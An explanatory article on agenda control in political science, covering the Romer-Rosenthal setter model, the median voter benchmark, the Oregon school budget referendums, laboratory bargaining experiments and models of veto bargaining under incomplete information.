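# Agenda control: the power of whoever proposes the options

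## What agenda control is

Agenda control is the power to decide which options other people can vote on, accept or refuse. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of it since the 1970s, mostly for legislatures, committees and referendums, where one body drafts a proposal and another has to approve it. Their central result is that the drafting body can move the outcome far towards its own goals, even though nothing passes without the other body's approval.

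In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal illustrated agenda control with a bridge. A highway department asks voters to approve a new bridge to replace an old one. The voters would pay for it through a special assessment, and if they vote no, the old bridge stays. The department wants to spend as much as it can.

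Suppose there are three voters. Ann would most like a bridge costing $3 million, Ben one costing $4 million and Carla one costing $6 million. The old bridge is in poor shape, so each would accept a much more expensive one rather than keep it: Ann up to $6 million, Ben up to $9 million and Carla up to $12 million. The department proposes $9 million. Ann votes no, Carla votes yes, and Ben, who is indifferent, also votes yes (Romer and Rosenthal assume that ties go to the proposal). The bridge passes two to one, although all three voters would have preferred a $6 million bridge to the $9 million one.

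This can happen even if everyone in the department is honest. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the service they run is important to the community and so value every extra unit of it highly.

### The terms

The literature uses several names for the same things. The table gives one name for each, with the common alternatives in brackets.

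| Term | Meaning | In the bridge vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer (setter) | Whoever decides which option or options go forward | The highway department |
| Chooser | The person or group that accepts, refuses or picks among the options put forward | The three voters, deciding by majority |
| Fallback (status quo, reversion point) | What happens if the chooser refuses every proposal | The old bridge stays |
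| Veto | The chooser's power to refuse a proposal and get the fallback | Any two voters can defeat the new bridge |
| Ideal point | The outcome an actor likes best, drawn as a position on a line or in a space | Ben's is $4 million |
| Acceptance set | All outcomes the chooser likes at least as well as the fallback | Ben's runs from about $2 million up to $9 million |
| Menu | The set of options the chooser sees | A single item, the $9 million bridge |
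| Closed rule | The chooser can only accept or refuse | The ballot paper asks for yes or no to $9 million |
| Open rule | The choosers may amend the proposal | At a town meeting, Ann moves to cut the figure to $4 million |

The proposer usually doesn't control the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal note that the law generally fixes it, for example at zero spending or at the previous year's budget. The fallback still matters a great deal because it determines the acceptance set. If the old bridge were in decent repair, Ben might accept only something between $3 million and $5 million.

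Only a majority can veto a proposal, so Ann ends up with a bridge she likes less than the old one and cannot prevent it. A person deciding alone would refuse anything worse than her fallback.

Closed rules are also common outside referendums. Under US "fast-track" procedures, for instance, the president negotiates a trade agreement and Congress then accepts or rejects it without amendment.

### The benchmark

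To tell whether the department gained from its position, we need to know what the voters would have got without it. The usual benchmark comes from the Scottish economist Duncan Black and relies on an assumption about preferences.

Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives tax rates as an example. A libertarian will favour a lower rate than a socialist, but both will like a rate less the further it is from their favourite. The three voters' preferences on bridge spending are also single-peaked.

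Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, showed that when a committee has an odd number of members with single-peaked preferences, the median member's ideal point beats every other option in a straight majority vote. The median member is the one with as many colleagues on one side as on the other. Ann and Ben vote for Ben's $4 million over any higher amount, and Ben and Carla vote for it over any lower amount. In general, the median member and everyone on the side away from the alternative form a majority for the median member's ideal point. An option that beats or ties with every other in pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet.

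Free competition between proposals leads to the same result. Suppose two candidates for mayor each promise a bridge, and each cares mainly about winning. If one promises $9 million, the other can promise $6 million and take all three votes. A promise of $5 million then beats $6 million with the votes of Ann and Ben, and $4 million beats $5 million with the same two. Once both candidates promise $4 million, neither can do better by changing the amount. Dropping to $3 million, for example, would lose Ben and Carla.

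So competition would have produced a $4 million bridge, but the department, as the only proposer, got $9 million. The $5 million difference is the effect of agenda control in this case, because the voters, their tastes and the majority rule are the same in both versions and only the right to propose differs.

Black did not include that right in his analysis. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions," he wrote. He assumed that somebody had put them forward and asked which would win. This was reasonable for his purpose, but it means that his theorem describes what happens once the median option has been proposed and does not guarantee that anyone will propose it.

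Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the median result does not carry over to choices that differ on more than one dimension, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Romer and Rosenthal found that it can fail even on a single dimension when the fallback, such as keeping an old bridge, is not a level of new spending and so has no place on the line. If the old bridge is good enough, Ann and Carla may both prefer it to Ben's favourite level of spending and outvote him.

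### Proposing and gatekeeping

The department's success depended on two powers that are easily confused. It could put the $9 million bridge on the ballot, and it could count on nobody else putting the $4 million bridge there. Without that exclusive right, the taxpayers' association would have submitted its own plan and won. Romer and Rosenthal compare this to a monopoly protected by barriers to entry, except that the barriers keep out rival proposals instead of rival firms.

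Gatekeeping is keeping an option from coming to a decision, and someone can do it without wanting to propose anything. Suppose the department's engineers like the old bridge. They submit nothing, and the old bridge stays, although every voter would gladly replace it for $4 million. A pure gatekeeper can only preserve the fallback. Moving the outcome to a new point it prefers would take the right to propose. The European Commission has both powers in the areas of EU policy where it alone may propose legislation.

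In *Setting the Agenda*, a study of the US House of Representatives, Cox and McCubbins similarly divide agenda power into positive rights, to propose a bill or speed it up, and negative rights, to delay or veto it. "Gatekeeping" is a less confusing word for the negative rights, because the chooser also has a veto. They define agenda power broadly, as the ability to influence "what gets voted on, when, and how". They also argue that blocking alone can have a large effect on policy in a legislature. If a party stops every bill that would move policy to the right, any change in policy will be to the left, however members vote.

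### Where the idea comes from

Interest in options that never reach a vote predates the formal models. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of his book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, the American political scientist Schattschneider (1960) argued that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that any population can divide along many lines, and each division produces a different majority. People who disagree about religion, for example, may be allies in a dispute over wages. Whoever decides which issue is contested therefore has a large influence on who wins.

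Schattschneider added that institutions also limit which issues get decided, without anyone having to intervene. He observed that Americans hold more elections than the rest of the world put together, yet there must be millions of issues on which they cannot vote. He argued that the surest way to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no forum for it. He called organization "the mobilization of bias", meaning that every set of procedures favours some conflicts and suppresses others.

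Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a criticism of how their colleagues measured power. In a 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl looked at who prevailed on the city's key issues. He found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this kind of method can only detect power over matters that come up for decision. It would miss the power of a group that could keep anything threatening to it from coming up.

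Bachrach and Baratz named this other face "nondecision-making". Their second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), described it as the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This definition is much broader than agenda control. It includes an official who uses the rules to keep a motion off the ballot, but also a culture where nobody thinks to draft one. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected to the term for this reason, arguing that it does not distinguish covert control by particular people from a general mobilization of bias.

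The formal models avoid the objection because they are much narrower. Each starts with a proposer, a rule and a fallback, and the results follow from those. The models also have different origins. Romer and Rosenthal took their budget-maximizing official from the economist William Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy, and cited neither Schattschneider nor Bachrach and Baratz.

### Persuasion, force and media agenda-setting

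Persuasion changes what the chooser wants or believes. If the department convinces Ben that the old bridge is about to collapse, his acceptance set grows and he may vote for $11 million. Agenda control changes only what is on the ballot. One official may well do both, and then it can be hard to tell which one decided the vote. The two still need different remedies. An independent engineer's report would help against a misleading campaign, but it would do little for a voter who already knows the facts and cannot propose a cheaper bridge.

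In research on the media, "agenda-setting" has another meaning: the way heavy news coverage leads the public to regard an issue as important. A month of front-page stories about failing bridges might explain why the town is voting on a bridge, but it would not explain the proposed bridge's price.

The line between agenda control and force is less obvious, because a take-it-or-leave-it offer can feel like coercion. Bachrach and Baratz argue that a person subject to power still decides whether to comply, whereas force takes that decision away. The sociologist Robert Bierstedt had classed a robber's demand for "your money or your life" as naked force because it reduces the victim's alternatives to two. In their view, a victim who hands over the wallet has yielded to power, and force begins only if the robber has to kill him to get it.

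A closed-rule ballot also reduces the alternatives to two, so by this test it counts as power. But a robber creates the danger that the victim faces by refusing, while the department leaves the old bridge as it was. Romer and Rosenthal speak of the setter's "threat" over the voters, but the setter threatens only to let the fallback happen.

Bachrach and Baratz also question whether this should be called power. They borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich to argue that if A always limits his demands to what he thinks B will accept, B's regular agreement does not show that A has power over B. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to approve can hardly claim to dominate it just because they all pass. The highway department also limited its demand, asking for $9 million because $10 million would have failed.

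The objection is valid but limited. It shows that a high approval rate is poor evidence of agenda control, and comparing the outcome with the benchmark gives better evidence. If the president's bills are the ones Congress would have written itself, he has gained nothing by proposing them. But the department anticipated its voters' reactions just as carefully and still got $5 million more than it would have under open competition.

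### What a veto is worth

Ben's vote decides the matter and he is free to refuse, yet he ends up exactly as well off as if the old bridge had stayed. His veto only protects him from anything worse than that fallback. Romer and Rosenthal point out that he cannot do better by holding out for the $4 million bridge, because their model has a single vote and no competing proposal will follow.

For someone who cannot propose, a veto is worth the least under strict conditions like those of the bridge vote, where the department knows every voter's preferences and makes one final offer. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, holds that any process involving voting contains some element of agenda control, and that nobody can predict its outcome without specifying five things. The value of Ben's veto depends on all of them: what the proposer wants, what the voters want, the rules of the game, whether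 the voters look ahead, and who knows what.

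## One offer, yes or no: the setter model

The bridge vote is an example of what political scientists call the setter model, with one proposer, one proposal and one vote. If the options are points on a line, we can calculate how far the proposer can move the outcome.

### The result on a line

Suppose a school superintendent asks voters to approve next year's budget. The median voter's ideal point, c, is $50 million. She dislikes a budget $10 million too large as much as one $10 million too small. The superintendent's ideal point, p, is $100 million. If the voters reject the proposal, the district gets a fallback budget, q, which the law fixes in advance at $20 million.

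The median voter accepts any budget that is at least as close to $50 million as the fallback is. The fallback is $30 million away, so her acceptance set runs from $20 million to $80 million. In general, when q is below c, the upper end of the set is c + (c − q), or 2c − q. The superintendent proposes the budget in this range that he likes best. That is his own ideal point if the range includes it, and the upper end if it doesn't:

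outcome = the smaller of p and 2c − q

In this case the budget is $80 million.

The median voter's choice decides the vote. Any voter with preferences of this kind will choose $80 million over $20 million if her ideal point is $50 million or more, because $50 million is halfway between the two. At least half the voters have ideal points that high. If the superintendent asked for $82 million, the halfway point would rise to $51 million, and the median voter and everyone with a lower ideal point would vote no.

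The table gives the outcome for several fallbacks, first with this superintendent and then with a more moderate one whose ideal point is $70 million. All figures are in millions of dollars, and the median voter's ideal point is always 50.

| Fallback (q) | Median voter accepts | Outcome if p = 100 | Outcome if p = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
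| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 65 | 35 to 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 90 | 10 to 90 | 90 | 70 |

When the fallback lies between the median voter's ideal point and the superintendent's, the budget stays at the fallback. If the fallback is $65 million, the median voter wants a smaller budget and both superintendents want a larger one. She would vote down any increase, and neither superintendent will propose a cut. If the fallback is $90 million, the moderate superintendent also thinks the budget is too large, so he proposes $70 million and she accepts.

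The formula holds only if the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. Ben's limit in the bridge vote is $9 million, but the formula would put it at $6 million. Romer and Rosenthal assumed only that preferences were single-peaked. Without the symmetry assumption, the proposer's best offer is the largest amount that a majority likes at least as much as the fallback, and the decisive voter may not be the median voter. In Romer and Rosenthal's version of the bridge vote, each of the three voters is decisive at some point as the old bridge gets better.

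### Why a bad fallback helps the proposer

As long as the fallback is below $50 million, lowering it by $1 million raises the budget that passes by $1 million, until that budget reaches the superintendent's ideal. He gains from the cut even though he wants more spending, because voters will approve a larger budget to avoid a worse fallback.

The direction of this effect doesn't depend on symmetry. If a voter has single-peaked preferences and prefers a $60 million budget to a fallback of $40 million, her ideal point must be above $40 million, so she likes $20 million even less. She will therefore still vote for the $60 million proposal if the fallback drops to $20 million, and other voters may join her.

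This leads to what Romer and Rosenthal called a "seemingly perverse and paradoxical result": most voters may be better off if the proposer can levy some tax without their consent. If the superintendent needs approval for every dollar, the fallback is zero and he gets $100 million. If the law lets him levy $40 million without approval, the fallback rises to $40 million and the most he can get approved is $60 million. Every voter whose ideal point is below $80 million, including the median voter, prefers the $60 million budget.

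The best fallback for the median voter, though, is her own ideal point. If the law let the superintendent levy $70 million without a vote, the budget would be $70 million, which is worse for her than $60 million.

Under agenda control, the size of the new bridge that voters approve depends on how bad the fallback, the old bridge, is. In a cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition shouldn't affect the best size for a new one, if a new one is worth building at all.

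Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument to "zero-base" budgeting, a reform that Congress was considering in the 1970s. Federal programs would lose their automatic claim to continued funding and would have to justify their whole budget at least every five years. The reform was meant to eliminate wasteful programs, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could strengthen agencies whose programs a majority wanted to keep. If a busy congressional committee let such an agency write the proposal, the agency could ask for a large budget, and the alternative would be no funding at all. In such cases, they argued, a fallback above zero would control spending better.

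But they also saw advantages in agenda control, pointing out that it always produces a decision and limits the effort needed to reach one, while open majority voting may fail to settle on anything.

### What the veto guarantees

The median voter's veto, like Ben's, protects her only from outcomes worse than the fallback. Whether she does better than the fallback depends on the proposer's goals. When the fallback is zero, she gains nothing from the first superintendent's $100 million budget but gains a lot from the moderate superintendent's $70 million budget.

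A member of a group who can be outvoted, like Ann, doesn't have this protection. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, showed that a proposer who will be back next year can win a majority for a plan that leaves every voter worse off than the fallback. In their example, a plan taxes each of 100 legislators' districts $10,000 and gives the whole $1 million to the proposer. He announces that next year he will tax the districts again but pay $10,001 each to 51 legislators, excluding anyone who votes no now. If the others are voting yes, a legislator who votes no won't stop the plan and will only lose a 51% chance of next year's payment. So the plan passes, whereas a person deciding alone could refuse both plans.

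### The Oregon school votes

Rosenthal conceded that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes a single issue, a proposer who knows what the voters want, and full turnout. Real votes rarely meet all these conditions, but school budget referendums in Oregon came fairly close. School officials drafted a budget, and local voters could only approve or reject it.

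Oregon also let researchers distinguish the setter model from open competition. If rival proposals compete freely, a district should spend what its median voter wants, whatever the fallback. If officials control the agenda, districts with a low fallback should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one. To test this, researchers need fallbacks that vary across districts and that the officials did not choose.

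An old tax limit provided them. Each district could levy a certain amount every year without a vote, and needed approval for anything above it. Romer and Rosenthal gave the amount, slightly simplified, as

fallback = base × 1.06^(year − 1916)

where the base depended on what the district had spent in 1916. By 1971, 55 years of growth at 6% had multiplied the base by almost 25. A district with a base of $10,000 could therefore raise nearly $250,000 without asking its voters, while a district with no base could raise nothing. No superintendent in 1971 could change what his district had spent in 1916.

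*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the theory to cover uncertain turnout and repeated votes, since an Oregon district could try again after a defeat. The main estimates followed in 1982, in work by Romer and Rosenthal and in *Asymmetric information and agenda control* (Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982). These studies started from the standard model, which explains school spending by what a typical household would want given its income, the number of children at school and its share of the tax bill. Adding the fallback to this model explained spending significantly better.

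*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) gives the most detailed figures, for 111 districts that voted in 1971. On average, officials proposed to spend $957 per student. The paper estimates that a fallback below about $211 per student was too low to keep the schools open. Districts just below this threshold proposed about 14% more than districts just above it. This fits the setter model, because officials can ask for more when the alternative is a closed school. In some districts, repeated no votes did close the schools for several months.

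The support is only partial, though. Above the threshold, proposals rose by about 0.2% for each 1% increase in the fallback. In the simple model, they should rise only when the fallback is already above the median voter's ideal point. Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 theory allows proposals to move in either direction when turnout is uncertain, so this finding neither refutes nor supports that version of the model. Below the threshold, the estimates rest on the assumption that the exact fallback made no difference, since the schools would close in any case. The Oregon estimates therefore show that the threat of closure raised spending, but they don't confirm the dollar-for-dollar effect in the formula.

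The voting results also depart from the simple model. A superintendent who knew exactly what would pass would never lose a vote, yet 42 of the 111 districts lost their first. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four only on the fourth attempt. After the first defeat, only ten districts cut their proposal by more than 2%, and 16 resubmitted the same figure. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out as closure came nearer, and that some opponents changed their minds.

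### What voters believed about the fallback

Oregon districts also received state aid, averaging $229 per student. They would have kept this money after a no vote, so it was part of the fallback. Yet spending was what one would expect if voters were almost completely unaware of the aid. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters took account of only about 3 cents of each dollar of aid.

Voters' ignorance of the state aid helped officials in two ways. Voters approved local taxes as if the state were contributing nothing, so the aid came on top of what they would have approved anyway and raised proposed spending by about 30%. Voters also thought the fallback was worse than it was. The average grant alone exceeded the $211 needed to keep schools open, so very few districts could have credibly threatened to close them if voters had known about the aid. In a substantial number of districts, this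 mistake let officials ask for a further 14%.

The evidence for this ignorance comes from spending figures, not voter interviews, so another cause could have produced the same pattern. But the model does imply that beliefs matter. A chooser compares a proposal with the fallback she expects, so a proposer can gain from her mistake without changing the fallback. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) later extended the model to cases where only the proposer knows what would follow a refusal.

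### Later evidence from schools

Districts with a large 1916 base may also have differed in some other way that affects spending. A change in Oregon's law allowed a better test. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation, if its voters rejected the proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budgets before and after the change. They found that the safety net sharply weakened the officials' power, as it should have if that power came from a bad fallback. This is the best evidence that the fallback itself affected spending.

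District size may also matter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York State school districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximizing official, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted.

Romer and Rosenthal took part in all of these studies. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, by a separate team (Stevens and Mason, 1996), examined Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986 and also found that decisions by school boards and administrators affected spending, along with the characteristics of the median voter. But in its data, large districts used state aid to replace local property tax, whereas Ladha and colleagues had estimated that aid did not reduce local taxes. So the finding about voters' ignorance is less secure than the finding about the fallback.

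The system these researchers tested no longer exists in its old form. In 1990 Oregon voters passed Measure 5, which capped local property taxes and, as Education Week (2003) reported, changed how the state's schools are financed. School budget votes are still common elsewhere. New York State alone holds about 750 a year, according to Evdokimov (2022).

Oregon districts still ask voters for additional money, and did so ten times in May 2026. OSBA (2026), the state's school boards association, reported from partial counts that most requests to renew an existing tax were passing and that every request for a new one had failed. The setter model could explain this, since voters who reject a renewal lose something they already have, but a simpler explanation is that a renewal doesn't raise anyone's taxes.

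### Offers that people refuse

The simplest version of the setter model is the ultimatum game, in which a laboratory experimenter can set the fallback and the payoffs exactly. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A chooser who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer her the smallest amount possible, or even nothing.

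People rarely play it this way. *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2005) reports that the most common offer is an equal split, and that proposers keep about 60% on average. A proposer may want to be fair, expect a low offer to fail, or both, and the offers alone don't show which.

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the idea on committees. One person could make a single proposal, and the committee chose between it and the fallback by majority vote. According to Palfrey, they found little support for the setter model, whether the options were a short list or positions on a line. The proposers did not take everything a majority should have been willing to give up. Eavey and Miller concluded that a monopoly on proposals lets the proposer bargain with a committee but not impose on it.

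The proposer still has an advantage. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied expertise and control of the agenda within the same committee setting, and found that a monopoly on either could influence the committee's choice. In the related bargaining experiments that Palfrey reviews, proposers also did better than the other members, but they took less than the theory allowed and their proposals sometimes failed.

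Adding a second proposer doesn't necessarily bring the outcome back to the median. Eavey (1987) found in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* that simply duplicating the bureau that makes the proposals was not enough in three-person committees. In the mayoral example, competition worked because both candidates wanted to win and were willing to undercut each other. Two superintendents who both want a large budget have less reason to undercut each other.

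### Why people refuse

Under the setter model, the proposer asks for the most that the chooser will accept, so the chooser gains almost nothing by saying yes. With a fallback of $20 million, a budget of $80 million leaves the median voter exactly as well off as a refusal would. Even if the superintendent asks for slightly less, the voter loses very little by refusing, so a fairly weak dislike of the offer may be enough to make her vote no.

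Other committee experiments suggest that this cost matters. In one by Eavey and Miller, three players chose among ten options by majority vote, and any of them could make proposals. Two players could do best by agreeing on an option that paid them $19.60 and $12.45 and left the third with $2.65. Another option paid all three $12.20. Eight of the ten committees chose the equal option, which cost the player who would have received $12.45 only 25 cents. In a similar experiment by Isaac and Plott, choosing the fair option cost one player $7, and only five of the 12 committees departed from the self-interested prediction.

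Sauermann and Kaiser (2010), in *Taking Others into Account*, caution that people may have had reasons to choose the equal option besides a willingness to give up a little money for fairness. It had the highest total payoff and the highest minimum payoff, and it was also the obvious choice for people trying to agree on something. To separate these motives, they had 120 students vote anonymously by computer in committees of five, where everyone could see everyone's payoffs. The results best fitted a theory in which people care about their own payoff and how it compares with the group's average. If this also applies to the ultimatum game, a person offered $1 out of $10 compares it with the $5 average as well as with the zero they would get by refusing.

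People also react to who made the offer. In *Pivotal decision making agenda power and collective responsibility attribution* (Caputo and Duch, 2024), one member of a group chose which of three ways of dividing money the group would vote on. The people affected could then punish the members, and when the proposal was less fair, they disproportionately punished the member who had proposed it. In a take-it-or-leave-it vote, the voter can punish the proposer more easily, by voting no.

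These motives shrink the acceptance set. Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is $50 million, and she insists on at least 40% of the greatest improvement that any budget could bring her. A fallback of zero is $50 million from her ideal, so a proposal has to be at least $20 million closer. The most she will accept then falls from $100 million to $80 million. With a fallback of $20 million, her limit falls from $80 million to $68 million, and with a fallback of $40 million, from $60 million to $56 million.

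The 40% figure is only an illustration, and voters may demand less from a superintendent, who doesn't pocket the extra money, than from someone dividing cash in a laboratory. In the example, a worse fallback still leads to a larger budget, as the model predicts, but each $1 million cut in the fallback now adds only $600,000. The superintendent's best proposal is also smaller. If the fallback is zero and he asks for the $100 million that the original formula allows, the voters refuse and the schools have no budget.

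## What the proposer and the chooser know

In the basic setter model, the proposer knows exactly what the chooser will accept, and the chooser knows exactly what the proposal contains and how much she would like it. In practice, either side may have to guess. A superintendent who asks for $100 million and loses the vote has misjudged his voters, which can't happen in the basic model.

### A proposer who has to guess

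Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer's ideal point is 1, and the chooser's ideal point, c, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its own ideal point, so an outcome of 0.5 gives the proposer a loss of 0.25. Squaring makes the proposer averse to risk, so it prefers a certain 0.5 to a coin toss between 0 and 1, which would give it an average loss of 0.5.

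A proposer that knows c follows the setter model. It offers 2c if c is below 0.5 and its own ideal point otherwise. Its expected loss is 1/6.

If only the chooser knows c, any offer may fail. She accepts an offer p when c is at least p/2, so she refuses with probability p/2. A refusal costs the proposer 1, which makes its expected loss

p/2 + (1 − p/2)(1 − p)²

The best single offer is 2/3. The chooser refuses it a third of the time, and the proposer's expected loss is 11/27, or about 0.41.

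In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) asked when a proposer in this position should offer a whole menu. Here it should, because letting the chooser have anything from 0 to 1 lowers the proposer's expected loss to 1/3. She picks her own ideal point and has no reason to refuse, although the proposer no longer controls where in that range the outcome lands.

A proposer who offers only 2/3 can add every option above it without being worse off, since anyone who would have accepted 2/3 either still takes it or picks something higher. This lowers the expected loss to 0.38. Adding the options below 2/3 as well leads some choosers who would have settled for 2/3 to pick less, but others who would have refused now pick something above the fallback. For a risk-averse proposer, the gain from the second group is larger than the loss from the first.

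Leaving gaps in the menu doesn't help either. If the proposer removes everything between 0.2 and 0.4, choosers with ideal points in the gap go to the nearer end. Half drop to 0.2 and half rise to 0.4, so the average outcome stays the same but the risk increases. Kartik and colleagues prove that no other menu, even one that includes lotteries, beats the full range as long as ideal points don't become more common towards the proposer's end of the scale. The full range is also best for any proposer who is risk-averse enough.

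The table compares the two sides' expected losses. If the chooser always got the fallback, hers would be 0.33.

| What the proposer does | Proposer's expected loss | Chooser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows c and makes the best offer | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't know c and offers 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Doesn't know c, but hears a message from the chooser before making one offer | 0.38 | 0.02 |
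| Doesn't know c and offers everything from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

When the proposer doesn't know c and has to offer the full menu, its loss doubles from 1/6 to 1/3 and the chooser's loss disappears. Keeping private what she would accept therefore gives the chooser bargaining power, even without any right to make proposals.

The third row of the table uses a model by the economist Steven Matthews in which the chooser can say something before the proposer makes its offer. She can bluff without penalty, but what she says still carries some information. If she threatens a veto, the proposer offers about 0.59, and if she doesn't, it offers 1. A chooser whose ideal point is above 0.79 is closer to 1 than to 0.59, so she has no reason to threaten. Both sides do better than when the proposer makes a single offer without hearing from the chooser, though not as well as with the full menu.

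### When privacy is worth less

The full menu depends on some choosers wanting little or no change from the fallback. If the proposer knows that c is at least 0.2, it knows that every chooser would accept 0.4, so it has no reason to offer anything lower.

The proposer's attitude to risk matters too. Suppose its loss grows in proportion to the outcome's distance from its ideal point, instead of the square of that distance, and the chooser's possible ideal points become more likely towards the proposer's end of the scale. Kartik and colleagues show that the proposer should then offer only its own ideal point and accept the risk of a veto. Between these extremes, the best menu is often a range with a minimum, such as everything from 0.5 to 1. The minimum rises as the chooser becomes more likely to agree with the proposer, because a veto is then less likely.

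So a chooser who probably shares the proposer's goals gets fewer options. Theories of delegation to experts usually predict the reverse, since in those theories choosers get options because they know more. Kartik and colleagues give an example from 2007, when the US Congress passed a war funding bill that set a deadline of April 2008 for withdrawing troops from Iraq. President George W. Bush vetoed it. Congress then passed a version that replaced the deadline with vague metrics, which left him more discretion than Congress seems to have wanted.

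They also apply the model to a salesperson who earns more commission on better products and decides which products to show a customer, who can buy only what she is shown. If wealthier customers tend to care more about quality, the salesperson shows them a smaller range that leaves out the cheaper products.

Suppose customers could prove their tastes to the salesperson. If they all did, some would be worse off than if none did, and no one would be better off. Full disclosure can still be an equilibrium, because if the salesperson assumes that anyone who stays silent cares a great deal about quality, no customer gains by staying silent. Privacy therefore protects a customer only if the salesperson doesn't draw that conclusion from her silence.

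### Coming back after a refusal

In the cases discussed so far, a refusal ended the bargaining. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can keep making offers until the chooser accepts one. The fallback stays in force until then, and both sides are patient, so a short delay matters little to them.

Being able to try again can weaken the proposer. Suppose the superintendent's ideal budget is $100 million and the fallback is zero. He doesn't know whether the median voter's ideal budget is $40 million or $60 million. Each side's loss is the distance between the actual budget and its ideal, so a voter whose ideal is $40 million would accept up to $80 million, and one whose ideal is $60 million would accept $100 million.

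The proposer would like to ask for $100 million and come down to $80 million if that fails. But a voter whose ideal point is $60 million also prefers $80 million to $100 million. If she expects the lower offer to follow soon, she refuses $100 million too, and the proposer ends up with about $80 million whichever voter he faces. Economists call this pattern of falling offers skimming. Sellers face the same problem when they can't keep prices high because patient customers wait for the next reduction.

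Ali and colleagues found that the superintendent may have a better strategy, which they call leapfrogging. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the voter's ideal point is $60 million. He starts by asking for just under $20 million. A voter whose ideal point is $40 million accepts, since this is much better than nothing. A voter whose ideal point is $60 million refuses, because she expects him to ask for $100 million next, which is no further from her ideal point than $20 million.

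Her refusal tells him which kind of voter she is. He now has no reason to come down from $100 million, and she accepts it. His expected budget is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = $84 million

which is more than the $80 million he gets by skimming. In this equilibrium, privacy does nothing for the voter whose ideal point is $60 million. She gets the same budget as if he had known her preferences from the start.

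Leapfrogging works on voters with single-peaked preferences because an offer can be too low for them as well as too high. A shop couldn't do this, because a low opening price would attract every customer.

Ali and colleagues give conditions under which a patient proposer can do almost as well as one who could commit in advance to a whole schedule of offers. The same game can also have skimming equilibria that are much better for the chooser. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. That depends on what each side expects of the other, and Ali and colleagues interpret these expectations as a norm.

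Privacy is safer in the earlier example, where c is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The full menu is already the proposer's best plan there, and some choosers want almost nothing beyond the fallback. With patient players, every equilibrium gives the proposer an expected loss of about 1/3, the same as offering the full menu and letting the chooser pick. A single final offer would give the proposer a larger expected loss.

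The Oregon school votes don't fit either pattern well, since few districts made more than a token cut after losing a first vote. But Oregon voters risked closing their schools by holding out, while this theory is about people who lose little by waiting.

### A chooser who can't see the proposal

In *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, Lupia (1992) considered voters who haven't had time to study the ballot. They know the fallback because they live with it, but they don't know what the proposal contains and have only a rough idea of what the proposer wants.

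In this model, the proposer asks for what it most wants. The superintendent who wanted $100 million had to settle for $80 million when the fallback was $20 million and the median voter wanted $50 million. If voters can't read his proposal, asking for less wins him no extra votes, so he asks for $100 million. Voters then compare the fallback with what they think he has proposed. The further the fallback is from what they want, the more likely they are to vote for the proposal.

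If voters know what the superintendent wants but can't read his proposal, he still doesn't compromise. They work out that he has asked for $100 million, vote it down and keep the $20 million budget. Knowing his preference keeps them from approving a budget they like less than the fallback, but the only possible outcomes are still the fallback and his ideal. He also does worse than if they could read the proposal, because he could then have won $80 million.

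Voters can still learn something from the fact that a proposal is on the ballot. In California in 1988, the average successful campaign to qualify an initiative for the November ballot spent $755,000, which nobody would pay for a trivial change. Suppose voters know that a campaign is worth its cost only if it moves the budget by at least $20 million. A voter whose ideal point is within $10 million of the fallback can then safely vote no without reading anything, because any proposal worth the cost must be further from her ideal point than the fallback is.

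An endorsement can have a similar effect. If a source voters trust tells them only that the proposal would raise spending, those who already think spending is too high know to vote no. If the median voter is one of them, the proposal can't pass.

Lupia tested the effect of costly proposals in the laboratory:

| | No information | Costly proposals | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes matching what a fully informed voter would choose | 67% | 73% | 95% |
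| Outcomes a fully informed majority would prefer | 55% | 86% | 92.5% |

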